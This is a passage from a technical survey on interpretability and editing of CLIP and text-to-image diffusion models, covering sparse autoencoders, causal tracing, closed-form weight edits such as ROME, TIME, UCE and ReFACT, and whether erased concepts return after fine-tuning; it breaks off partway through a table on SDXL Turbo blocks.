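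### Matryoshka SAEs

A TopK SAE uses the same number of features for a blank wall as for a crowded street. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this with a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. During training, it reconstructs each activation several times, using the 64 strongest features, then the 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

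$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|x-\hat x_{k_i}\|_2^2,\qquad k_1<k_2<\dots<k_h .$$

The strongest features have to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, and the weaker ones add detail. After training, the researchers removed the limit on how many features each image can activate. They applied the method to CLIP's final image vector, which has 768 numbers in ViT-L, rather than to patches.

With 6,144 features and larger weights $\alpha_i$ for small $k_i$, the SAE left 0.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2 per cent for a TopK SAE trained with $k=64$. On average, 82.9 per cent of its features were inactive, which left about 1,050 active. Doubling the dictionary raised the inactive share to 88.4 per cent, but it also raised the number of active features to about 1,425. Since 768 suitable directions are enough to rebuild any vector of 768 numbers exactly, an accurate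 reconstruction from more than a thousand features is weak evidence that each feature is meaningful.

The researchers also tried to name the features by comparing their directions with CLIP's vectors for common words. A name counted as valid if the similarity exceeded 0.42 and was at least twice that of the second-best word, and if no other feature matched the word better. Only 140 of the 6,144 features passed, compared with 238 for the TopK SAE with $k=64$. The absolute numbers are probably too low, because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates such as "blue", "bleu" and "blau", which can make a clear feature fail. Even so, better reconstruction did not produce more nameable features.

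The named features are still useful for examining other models that use CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a gender classifier on CLIP's image vectors, then adjusted individual features. Increasing the "bearded" or "glasses" feature moved the classifier's prediction towards male, and increasing "blonde" moved it towards female. These effects agreed with a statistical analysis of the features over the dataset.

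### Why so many features are active at once

In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues report that SAEs on CLIP's ViT-B/32 need about 500 active features per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token for the language model GPT-2 Small. They suggest four explanations:

- Images may contain more information per token than text, and may lack the highly uneven frequencies of words.
- Patches are large. ViT-B/32 divides a picture into only about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024.
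- The CLS token and the patch tokens have different statistics, so each may need a different number of features.
- The training methods come from language models and may suit images badly.

To test the second explanation, they adjust for the number of tokens. A full GPT-2 input has about 20 times as many tokens as an image, and $500/20=25$ falls within GPT-2's L0 range. But L0 is already an average per token, so dividing it again changes what it measures. Comparing totals makes more sense. An image activates about $50\times500=25{,}000$ features, counting repeats, and a full GPT-2 input activates between 12,000 and 76,000. An image thus activates roughly as many features as several hundred words of text, though a patch is still less sparse than a word. A full input is also GPT-2's maximum of 1,024 tokens, and a passage of 100 tokens would activate only 1,200 to 7,400 features.

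Patch size probably explains only part of the gap between 500 active features and the eight per token in the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues. That dictionary uses 14-pixel patches and explains over 88 per cent of the variance, which fits the prediction that smaller patches need fewer features. However, a 32-pixel patch has only about five times the area of a 14-pixel one, while the feature count is more than 60 times higher. The models and SAEs also differ in other ways.

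Much also depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues list SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs with different sparsity penalties:

| Variance explained, layer 0 | Active features | Variance explained, layer 5 | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.2% | 57 | 76.8% | 368 |
| 91.0% | 85 | 81.0% | 507 |
| 94.3% | 160 | 88.2% | 930 |
| 98.7% | 598 | 98.3% | 1,841 |

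In layer 0, explaining the last ten percentage points of variance requires ten times as many features. Layer 5 needs hundreds of features even for a mediocre reconstruction, so the accuracy target does not fully explain the feature counts either.

The Prisma results contain good evidence for the fourth explanation. In eleven of the twelve SAEs trained only on patch tokens, the penalty $\lambda$ was at most $3\times10^{-7}$, and between 750 and 1,010 features were active. The other SAE had a penalty of $10^{-4}$ and used 89 features, though it explained only 72 per cent of the variance. The comparison is even clearer for the CLS token, where Joseph and colleagues trained two types of SAE on the same layers:

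| Layer | ReLU SAE: active features | Variance explained | TopK SAE: active features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 623 | 76% | 64 | 87% |
| 9 | 522 | 74% | 64 | 85% |
| 10 | 534 | 74% | 64 | 86% |
| 11 | 386 | 65% | 64 | 84% |

The TopK SAEs reconstruct the token better with a sixth to a tenth as many active features, so most of the ReLU SAEs' density in these layers comes from how they were trained, not from CLIP. Having few active features does not guarantee that they are clean. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features with 64 and 128 active at once, and suspect that images need more.

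Some of the density may still be real. Patches near the centre of a photograph, where the subject usually is, activate more features than those at the edge. In the Prisma SAEs trained on all tokens, the CLS token activates fewer than 50 residual-stream features in the first three layers, before it has gathered much from the image, and over 1,000 in the last three. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that information about a patch's position occupies about two dimensions in later layers. Every patch has a position, so this information isn't sparse, but an SAE still has to represent it with features.

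The figure of 500 thus depends on the SAE as well as the model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction in image models follows the same trend as in language models. A fair comparison of image and language models would need SAEs of the same type with the same explained variance, and image models with several patch sizes.

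### Reconstructions that lower the loss

Joseph and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's activations with imperfect SAE reconstructions sometimes makes the model slightly better, although it should normally make it worse. With TopK SAEs on the CLS token, the classification loss fell at layers 7 and above, with the largest drop at layer 11, from 6.7622 to 6.7578. They suggest that the SAE removes noise.

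The effect is very small. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand categories gives a loss of $\ln 1000=6.908$, so the unmodified CLIP appears to be barely better than chance, although it classifies most of these pictures correctly. The likely reason is that the evaluation left out the learned scale $\tau$, which CLIP uses to enlarge differences between similarities. Without it, the loss is roughly

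$$L\approx\ln 1000-(s_{\text{correct}}-\bar s),$$

where $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the image's similarity to the right category and $\bar s$ its average similarity to all of them. The SAE then raised this margin from about 0.146 to 0.150. DINO has a loss of 1.885 without an SAE, far below chance, and there the best result was 1.869, in layer 7.

A lower loss also does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) inserted a Prisma SAE at layer 11 and measured a fall in ImageNet accuracy from 68.8 to 67.5 per cent. That SAE had hundreds of active features, so it was not the TopK SAE that lowered the loss. The TopK SAE's effect on accuracy remains unknown. Noise removal may explain the lower loss, but so may the training data. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet pictures, so their reconstructions may favour directions that are useful for ImageNet's categories.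 If so, the improvement should disappear on other kinds of images.

### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained the same SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. To compare two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ with $n$ features each, they paired every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible:

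$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

Identical dictionaries score 1, while TopK SAEs on DINOv2 scored about 0.5, even after training on more than 250 million tokens. The researchers interpret this, as a rough approximation, to mean that half of the features reappear in another run and the other half are new. The average alone isn't enough to confirm this, since it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a mediocre match. In their example, the second most important feature for recognising rabbits had a similarity of 0.58 to its closest match in another run.

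This weakens conclusions drawn from the absence of a feature, such as the Brazil feature missing in DINOv2. It weakens the suppression experiments less, because suppressing the relevant direction changes "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker" whether or not another SAE finds that direction.

The archetypal SAE makes the dictionary more stable by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows small deviations and reconstructs activations as well as standard SAEs do. Fel and colleagues report that this version is about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods and better at separating artificial mixtures of images.

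Stability does not prove that these are the features the network uses, since any strict enough rule would give repeatable results. The restriction may even exclude some real features. If "fluffy" only ever occurs together with an animal, no average of real activations contains fluffiness alone. The 32,000-feature DINOv2 dictionary uses the same restriction, and *Into the Rabbit Hull* questions whether single directions are the right description. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which lies within the region they span, and a token adds up many such averages. Fel and colleagues therefore propose that a concept is a bounded region around a typical example, such as a rabbit among animals. If so, pushing an activation further and further along one direction, as the steering test on CLIP does, would eventually move it out of the region where the concept applies.

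*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* counted DINOv2 features that almost perfectly capture a category broader than ImageNet's specific classes. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features did so, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original coordinates. The SAEs found structure that random directions miss, although these features make up only 0.1 per cent of the dictionaries.

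*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compares SAEs trained on activations from DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 with SAEs trained on centroids, another set of vectors derived from the same models. The centroid features were more useful for classifying new images, and those from DINOv2 had closer counterparts in DINOv3. Two activation dictionaries may therefore match poorly because of what the SAEs were trained on, even when the models have much in common.

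### Training CLIP to be sparse

Since an SAE can only approximate a finished model, Qin and colleagues built sparsity into CLIP itself. They enlarged the final image and text vectors of a ViT-L model from 768 to 55,296 dimensions and applied ReLU to remove negative values. Two vectors without negative values have a similarity of zero only if they share no active features, so CLIP's loss encourages unrelated images and texts to use different features.

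The sparse CLIP model was trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, and fewer than 1 per cent of its features were active for a typical input. Its average accuracy on six ImageNet-style tests was 75.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, though on ImageNet itself it scored 77.1 per cent to the ordinary model's 78.0. It was also worse at finding the right image for a caption, ranking the correct image first in 43.7 per cent of cases, compared with 45.5 for the ordinary model. Qin and colleagues suspect that this is because the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

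Most features respond to both images and text, so it is easy to name them by looking up the words that activate them most. To compare them with SAE features, the researchers used clarity, the image-similarity score that Liu and colleagues also used. On ImageNet, a sparser version of the model scored 0.559, a Prisma SAE 0.519, and the dataset as a whole 0.485. The sparser model activated 344 features per image and the SAE 916. The comparison is uneven because the Prisma SAE belongs to a smaller CLIP model and was trained only on ImageNet. Even so, hundreds of features were active in a model trained to be sparse, which suggests that representing an image may really take more features than representing a word.

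The larger final layer increases the image encoder's parameter count by 14 per cent, and Qin and colleagues could not rule out that the gains in accuracy come from the extra parameters rather than from sparsity. Only the final vectors are sparse, so explaining how the model computes them still requires SAEs or similar tools in earlier layers. The features also do not carry over to the ordinary CLIP models already in use.

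## Causal tracing and closed-form editing in text-to-image models

Research on where image generators store knowledge began with a method for finding facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that lead GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts the input and then restores single activations from a clean run. They corrupted the input by adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer.

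Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject.

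They tested this by rewriting facts in a single middle MLP. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's second weight matrix $W_0$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for a key $k$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the key that stands for the Space Needle and search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace $W_0$ with

$$W=W_0+\frac{(v-W_0k)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k},$$

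where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. The new matrix returns exactly $v$ for $k$ and changes the output for other common keys as little as possible. Finding $v$ takes some optimisation, but the weights then change in one step, which makes this a closed-form edit.

### Tracing Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. For a caption such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vector for the artist's name and then restored one layer at a time. They restored each U-Net layer at every denoising step.

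The researchers used CLIP-Score, the similarity that CLIP computes between the finished image and the original caption, because an image has no single correct answer whose probability they could measure. They tested 168 captions for objects, 560 for styles and 560 for colours, along with captions for actions. They used people's judgments of the restored images for ten prompts per attribute to set the minimum CLIP-Score for calling a layer causal. CLIP-Score is convenient but not independent of the model being tested, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP.

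Causal layers were spread across many of the U-Net's 70 layers, and their positions depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers mattered little, and most causal layers were self-attention layers or convolutional blocks.

This is surprising because the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and restoring one leaves the other 15 still delivering the noisy prompt. A self-attention layer's output from the clean run, in contrast, carries information that earlier layers have already computed from the prompt. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole prompt, and restoring certain single layers still brought back nearly the original picture. Causal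 tracing therefore finds layers that information passes through, which need not be the layers whose weights store it.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, but only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last subject token restored the image. This held for all four attributes. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding states were in the middle MLPs. Part of the reason for the difference may be that Stable Diffusion's U-Net reads the vectors of all tokens, and tokens after the subject copy information from it layer by layer. Restoring a state in a late layer therefore corrects one token after the noise has already reached the others.

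### DIFF-QUICKFIX and the ridge formula

A single causal state is a convenient target, and Basu and colleagues built an editing method around it, DIFF-QUICKFIX. It changes one matrix, the output matrix $W_0$ of that first self-attention layer. The user supplies pairs of captions, each consisting of a phrase to change and a phrase to replace it. For the last subject token, let $c_i$ be the vector that the first phrase sends into the matrix, and $v_i$ the vector that comes out for the second. The new matrix minimises

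$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\,\|W-W_0\|^2 .$$

The first term favours the replacement, and the second keeps the weights close to their original values. Statisticians know this as ridge regression. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_ic_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Take a matrix that initially leaves every vector unchanged, $W_0=I$, and a single edit that should turn $c=(1,0)$ into $v=(0,1)$. Then

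$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\lambda&0\\1&\lambda\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda&0\\0&\lambda\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}&0\\[2pt]\frac{1}{1+\lambda}&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the output for the edited phrase and for two phrases that nobody asked to change.

| Input | Before | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited phrase (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.09, 0.91) |
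| Bystander (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.05, 1.35) |
| Unrelated phrase (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With $\lambda=1$ the edit gets only halfway. With $\lambda=0.1$ it nearly succeeds, but the bystander now points in almost the same direction as the replacement. For a single pair, the formula simplifies to

$$Wx=W_0x+\frac{c^\top x}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}\,(v-W_0c),$$

so every input $x$ moves in proportion to its overlap with $c$. The bystander has an overlap of 0.6 and moves 60 per cent as far as the edited phrase at any value of $\lambda$. A larger penalty makes both movements smaller without separating them.

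DIFF-QUICKFIX edits a model in less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods Basu and colleagues compared it with, and it lowered CLIP-Scores for the removed concepts about as much. When they changed the model's president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the images' similarity to the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. They also removed 50 artistic styles from one model. As evidence that neighbouring concepts survive, they show that the model can still imitate Monet after losing Van Gogh's style, but this is an example rather than a measured rate.

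### What TIME, UCE and ReFACT edit

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) had already used the ridge formula in TIME, a method for changing what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. For example, Stable Diffusion draws red roses when the prompt is "a pack of roses". To make them blue, TIME edits the key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers so that "roses" gets the keys and values it has in "a pack of blue roses", where the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into it. These matrices make up 2.2 per cent of the diffusion model's parameters. They act only on the text, so one edit applies to every image and every denoising step.

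Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits with $\lambda=0.1$. The desired attribute appeared in 88.1 per cent of images for the edited prompt, up from 10.5 per cent, and in 69.0 per cent for related prompts, up from 12.3 per cent. For prompts that the edit should have left alone, the share of images with the usual appearance fell from 90.1 to 68.3 per cent, which is the bystander problem from the example. They also varied $\lambda$ for an edit that puts cows on a beach. At low values, the edit also moved goats to the beach, and at high values, it no longer worked for paintings of cows.

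Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changed the penalty. Their method, UCE, edits the same kind of matrices but takes an explicit list $P$ of concepts to preserve alongside the list $E$ of concepts to edit:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

If $P$ contains only the coordinate axes, each scaled by $\sqrt\lambda$, this becomes TIME's formula. TIME thus protects all directions equally, whether or not any word uses them. With the bystander (0.6, 0.8) on the preserved list, the edit in the example becomes

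$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

It turns (1, 0) into exactly (0, 1) and leaves the bystander unchanged. However, it moves the unrelated phrase (0, 1), which the ridge edit did not change, to (0.75, 0.25). UCE protects the listed concepts partly by shifting the change onto unlisted ones. A real text vector has hundreds of dimensions instead of two, which leaves more room to protect both.

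That room is limited, as Gandikota and colleagues found when they erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. FID in the table measures how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Artists erased | CLIP-Score on ordinary captions | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

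The model followed ordinary captions nearly as well as before after up to about 100 erasures, but had largely stopped doing so after 500. With 500 erasures, each matrix has to satisfy 1,000 constraints, half of which conflict with its original weights, and its input vectors have only 768 numbers.

UCE can also balance attributes, such as the gender of doctors. It adds small multiples of the attributes' vectors to the target for "doctor", generates images, counts how often each attribute appears and adjusts the multiples. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, UCE adds it to the preserved list so that later edits to other professions do not change it.

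*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) stays closest to ROME. It edits the second matrix of one MLP in the text encoder, 0.24 per cent of the model's parameters. ROME's way of choosing $v$ did not work well for CLIP, so ReFACT searches for a value that moves the encoder's final vector for "The Prince of Wales" towards "Prince William" and away from "Prince Charles" and unrelated phrases.

| Method | Weights it changes | What limits the side effects |
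|---|---|---|
| TIME | Keys and values in all cross-attention layers | Equal penalty on all directions |
| UCE | Keys and values in cross-attention layers | List of preserved concepts |
| DIFF-QUICKFIX | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Equal penalty on all directions |
| ReFACT | Second matrix of one MLP in the text encoder | Statistics of ordinary text |

Arad and colleagues compared ReFACT with TIME on the TIME prompts. ReFACT succeeded on 98.2 per cent of edited prompts and 88.0 per cent of related prompts, compared with 83.2 and 64.1 per cent for TIME. ReFACT's advantage was smaller on unrelated prompts, of which it left 79.2 per cent unchanged and TIME 76.0 per cent. On a second dataset, of roles and appearances, ReFACT left 95.4 per cent of unrelated prompts unchanged and TIME 75.4 per cent, but TIME had to be adapted to handle those prompts. ReFACT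 is weaker on faces, because editing one facial feature can turn the person into somebody else, whereas TIME keeps the face recognisable.

### SD-XL, DeepFloyd and LOCOGEN

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single causal state again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, a larger successor, or in DeepFloyd, a generator from another group. Only about 5 per cent of the layers in SD-XL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal layers.

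SD-XL combines two CLIP-type text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, an encoder from language research. The researchers concluded that the single state appears only when a model's sole text encoder is one CLIP encoder. This fits all the models they tested, but they tested only a few, and those models differ in other ways. DIFF-QUICKFIX therefore depends on a peculiarity of the early Stable Diffusion models.

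LOCOGEN, a replacement for causal tracing, works without adding noise. Most cross-attention layers receive the original prompt, "A house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive a prompt without the artist. The experimenter tries every position for this window of layers and measures how much the image still resembles the original caption. If no position removes the style, the experimenter widens the window by one layer and repeats the search. For facts, the experimenter instead measures how closely the image matches the new fact, such as a different British monarch.

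Causal tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to restore the style, while LOCOGEN tests whether the style still appears when a few layers never receive it. LOCOGEN suits a model in which many layers receive the same prompt, because it does not require any single layer to outweigh all the others. The table gives the first layer of the best window, counting only cross-attention layers.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
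|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Three of SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style or facts, and five were enough to control objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images from before and after such swaps, and 92.6 per cent of their judgments confirmed that the attribute had changed.

OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, had the same control points as the original. Basu and colleagues suggest that the location of control points depends more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited its control points. Comparing two models with the same architecture, each trained from scratch, would be a better test.

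In DeepFloyd, the control points depended on the prompt. The window began at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States", though both prompts concern who holds an office. Anyone editing the model would have to search for the window again for each concept.

LOCOEDIT then applies the ridge formula to the key and value matrices in the window. It removed styles and objects and updated facts in both versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenJourney and SD-XL, although it weakened styles less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. In DeepFloyd it failed even at the right layers. The formula changes the output for the last token of the subject. In CLIP's text encoder, tokens draw only on earlier ones, so the last token contains information about the entire name. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, attention runs in both directions, so other tokens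 also contain information about the subject, and the edit does not change their outputs.

### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three generators that use a transformer instead of a U-Net: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, SANA with 10 and FLUX with 57. They did not try every window of layers but ranked the blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image tokens. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, this contribution is

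$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v$ the token's value vector and $W_o$ the head's output matrix. They averaged it over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and took the $K$ highest-ranking blocks.

A large contribution does not prove that the block matters, so the researchers checked with a swap like LOCOGEN's. They gave the selected blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". In FLUX, the text vectors change from block to block, so they had to run both prompts through the whole model and copy the neutral prompt's text vectors into the selected blocks.

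Knowledge was concentrated in a few of SANA's blocks and more spread out in PixArt-α. Its distribution also varied by subject within a single model. In FLUX, the swap removed landmarks, celebrities and copyrighted characters much more easily than animals. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80 per cent of artists, but Picasso's style took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve.

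The ranking is quick but imperfect. On PixArt-α, the researchers also tried every set of six adjacent blocks. The best set lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six top-ranked blocks. A perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the best set, since it can choose any six blocks, adjacent or not.

Zarei and colleagues then erased the styles of 30 artists from PixArt-α by fine-tuning. Training only five of the 28 blocks removed the styles about as well as training all of them, did less damage to other concepts, ran 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory. Training fewer weights would probably limit the damage whichever blocks were chosen, so a comparison with five low-ranking blocks would test the localisation better.

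Closed-form editing is harder to transfer to FLUX because the formulas need a fixed vector $c$ for each phrase, and FLUX has no such vector beyond the first block. PixArt-α and SANA keep separate cross-attention, but neither uses a CLIP text encoder, so an edit to one token might fail in them as it did in DeepFloyd.

### Whether localisation predicts where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, which is meant to locate where a model stores a fact, barely helps predict whether an edit will succeed once the layer is known. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8. At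 layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success in GPT-J was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edit. Tracing helped most when the edit imitated the tracing experiment by making the model give the right answer to a noisy input, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers can store the same information in several components. If they do, an edit can override a fact in one place while the original remains in another.

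Researchers still choose layers by causal tracing despite this result. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing on the language model Gemma 2 2B and edited layers 3 to 10, where MLPs mattered most relative to attention.

DIFF-QUICKFIX provides the best evidence for localisation in image generators. Its edits worked in the text encoder's first self-attention layer and had no visible effect in the other eleven. But ReFACT succeeds for more than nine prompts in ten by editing MLPs at layers 7 and 9 of the same kind of encoder, where causal tracing found nothing. The methods choose the target value $v$ differently. DIFF-QUICKFIX uses the layer's own output for the replacement phrase, while ReFACT searches for a value that produces the right encoder output. DIFF-QUICKFIX's edits may therefore have failed in later layers because its target was crude, not because those layers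 lack the knowledge. TIME and UCE are also counterexamples, since both edit the cross-attention layers that causal tracing had mostly ruled out.

LOCOGEN predicts the success of LOCOEDIT better, but the two are nearly the same intervention. LOCOGEN feeds the replacement prompt to a few layers, and LOCOEDIT changes those layers so that the original prompt produces the replacement's keys and values. An editor can therefore use the swap to see what a perfect edit would achieve before changing any weights. A successful swap is weaker evidence that those layers store the concept, because blocking a word where it enters the network would have the same effect even if the knowledge were stored later in the network.

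### Whether an erased concept is gone

Companies that publish a model's weights cannot rely on filters around it, because users can switch them off. Closed-form edits have an advantage here because they change the weights themselves, whereas concept removal with SAEs acts on activations while the model runs. But an edit to the keys and values changes only how the model processes certain phrases, and leaves the rest of the U-Net, which turns those values into brushstrokes or faces, unchanged.

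In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that reduce its ability to depict it. Using different kinds of input, they tested several methods of each type, including UCE, which some of them had worked on. UCE behaved like a method that steers away, reliably suppressing concepts that a prompt named directly but leaving clear traces under other tests. More thorough methods left fewer traces but did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 75 per cent of images after UCE edits and in 52 to 53 per cent after the two most thorough methods. Some methods that looked thorough in one test failed another, so a single test cannot establish that a concept is gone.

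Erased concepts can also return by accident when people fine-tune a published model on a few pictures of their own, as they often do. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports this for concepts removed with the erasure method MACE. In one case, a model that had been edited to erase cars generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether erased concepts return after unrelated fine-tuning. They used several methods to erase the concept of a gun from Stable Diffusion models, then fine-tuned the models on four pictures of a dog. After a UCE edit, guns appeared for 8 per cent of test prompts before fine-tuning and 10 to 14 per cent afterwards, depending on the type of fine-tuning. For an erasure method that itself relies on fine-tuning, the rate rose from 2 per cent to between 6 and 24 per cent. The rates all change in steps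 of two points, which suggests about 50 prompts, so UCE's increase would be one to three images. On ordinary prompts, the closed-form edit erased the concept less completely at first, but fine-tuning weakened it less.

Li and colleagues also used localisation to make erasure last. They identified 30 attention heads whose outputs hardly change during fine-tuning and prevented their erasure method from altering them. After fine-tuning on the dog, the concept returned for 6 per cent of prompts, compared with 34 per cent when the method could alter every head. But protecting 30 random heads reduced the rate to 4 per cent. The choice of heads made a clear difference only for prompts designed to bring the concept back, for which protecting the stable heads worked much better. None of these methods, including theirs, can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone fine-tunes the model on pictures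 of it.

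## Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

CLIP's layers each process a picture once, but a diffusion model applies the same weights at every denoising step, from nearly pure noise to an almost finished picture. The activations at a given point in the network therefore change greatly during a single generation, so researchers have to choose whether to train one SAE per step, one SAE for all steps, or an SAE that takes the step as an extra input. The activations also form a grid, so each feature has a map of where in the picture it is active.

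Features in a diffusion model are easy to test because an experimenter can add a feature's direction to the activations and look at the resulting image. With CLIP, the same test only shifts similarity scores. However, striking images are easy to select, and a few of them are weak evidence about the thousands of other features in a dictionary.

In an early, informal example, the blog post *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on 1.4 million CLIP image vectors. Daujotas then edited single features and generated pictures from the edited vectors with Kandinsky, a diffusion model that accepts such vectors as input. There were features for golden retrievers, image borders and "there being two of something", and editing several features together could transfer a subject from one picture to another. However, only 35 per cent of the 163,000 features ever activated.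 In a second post, *Case study: Interpreting, manipulating, and controlling CLIP*, Daujotas reported that several features often seemed to represent the same thing, which made steering harder. These edits take place before denoising begins, so they don't show how the picture forms during denoising.

### The four blocks of SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations inside the image generator SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Running it in a single step avoids the problem of noise levels that change between steps.

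The model's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn, compared the pictures by eye and kept the four blocks with the largest effects. For each one, they trained a TopK SAE on what the block adds to the residual stream:

$$\Delta_{ij}=D^{\text{out}}_{ij}-D^{\text{in}}_{ij}.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the position in a 16-by-16 grid. Pictures for 1.5 million prompts supplied 384 million vectors per block. Each dictionary has 5,120 features, four times the length of a vector, and the best SAEs keep 160 of them active. To intervene, the experimenter adds a feature's direction $f$ with a strength $A_{ij}$ that can differ between positions:

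$$\Delta'_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}+A_{ij}\,f .$$

The table lists the blocks in the order the network applies them. The last column gives the effect of strongly suppressing a feature, measured as the average change in pixel values where the feature was active divided by the change elsewhere.

| Block | Proposed role | Typical effect of its features | Change where active, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
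| down.2.1 | Composition | Add or remove whole elements of the scene | 1.3 |
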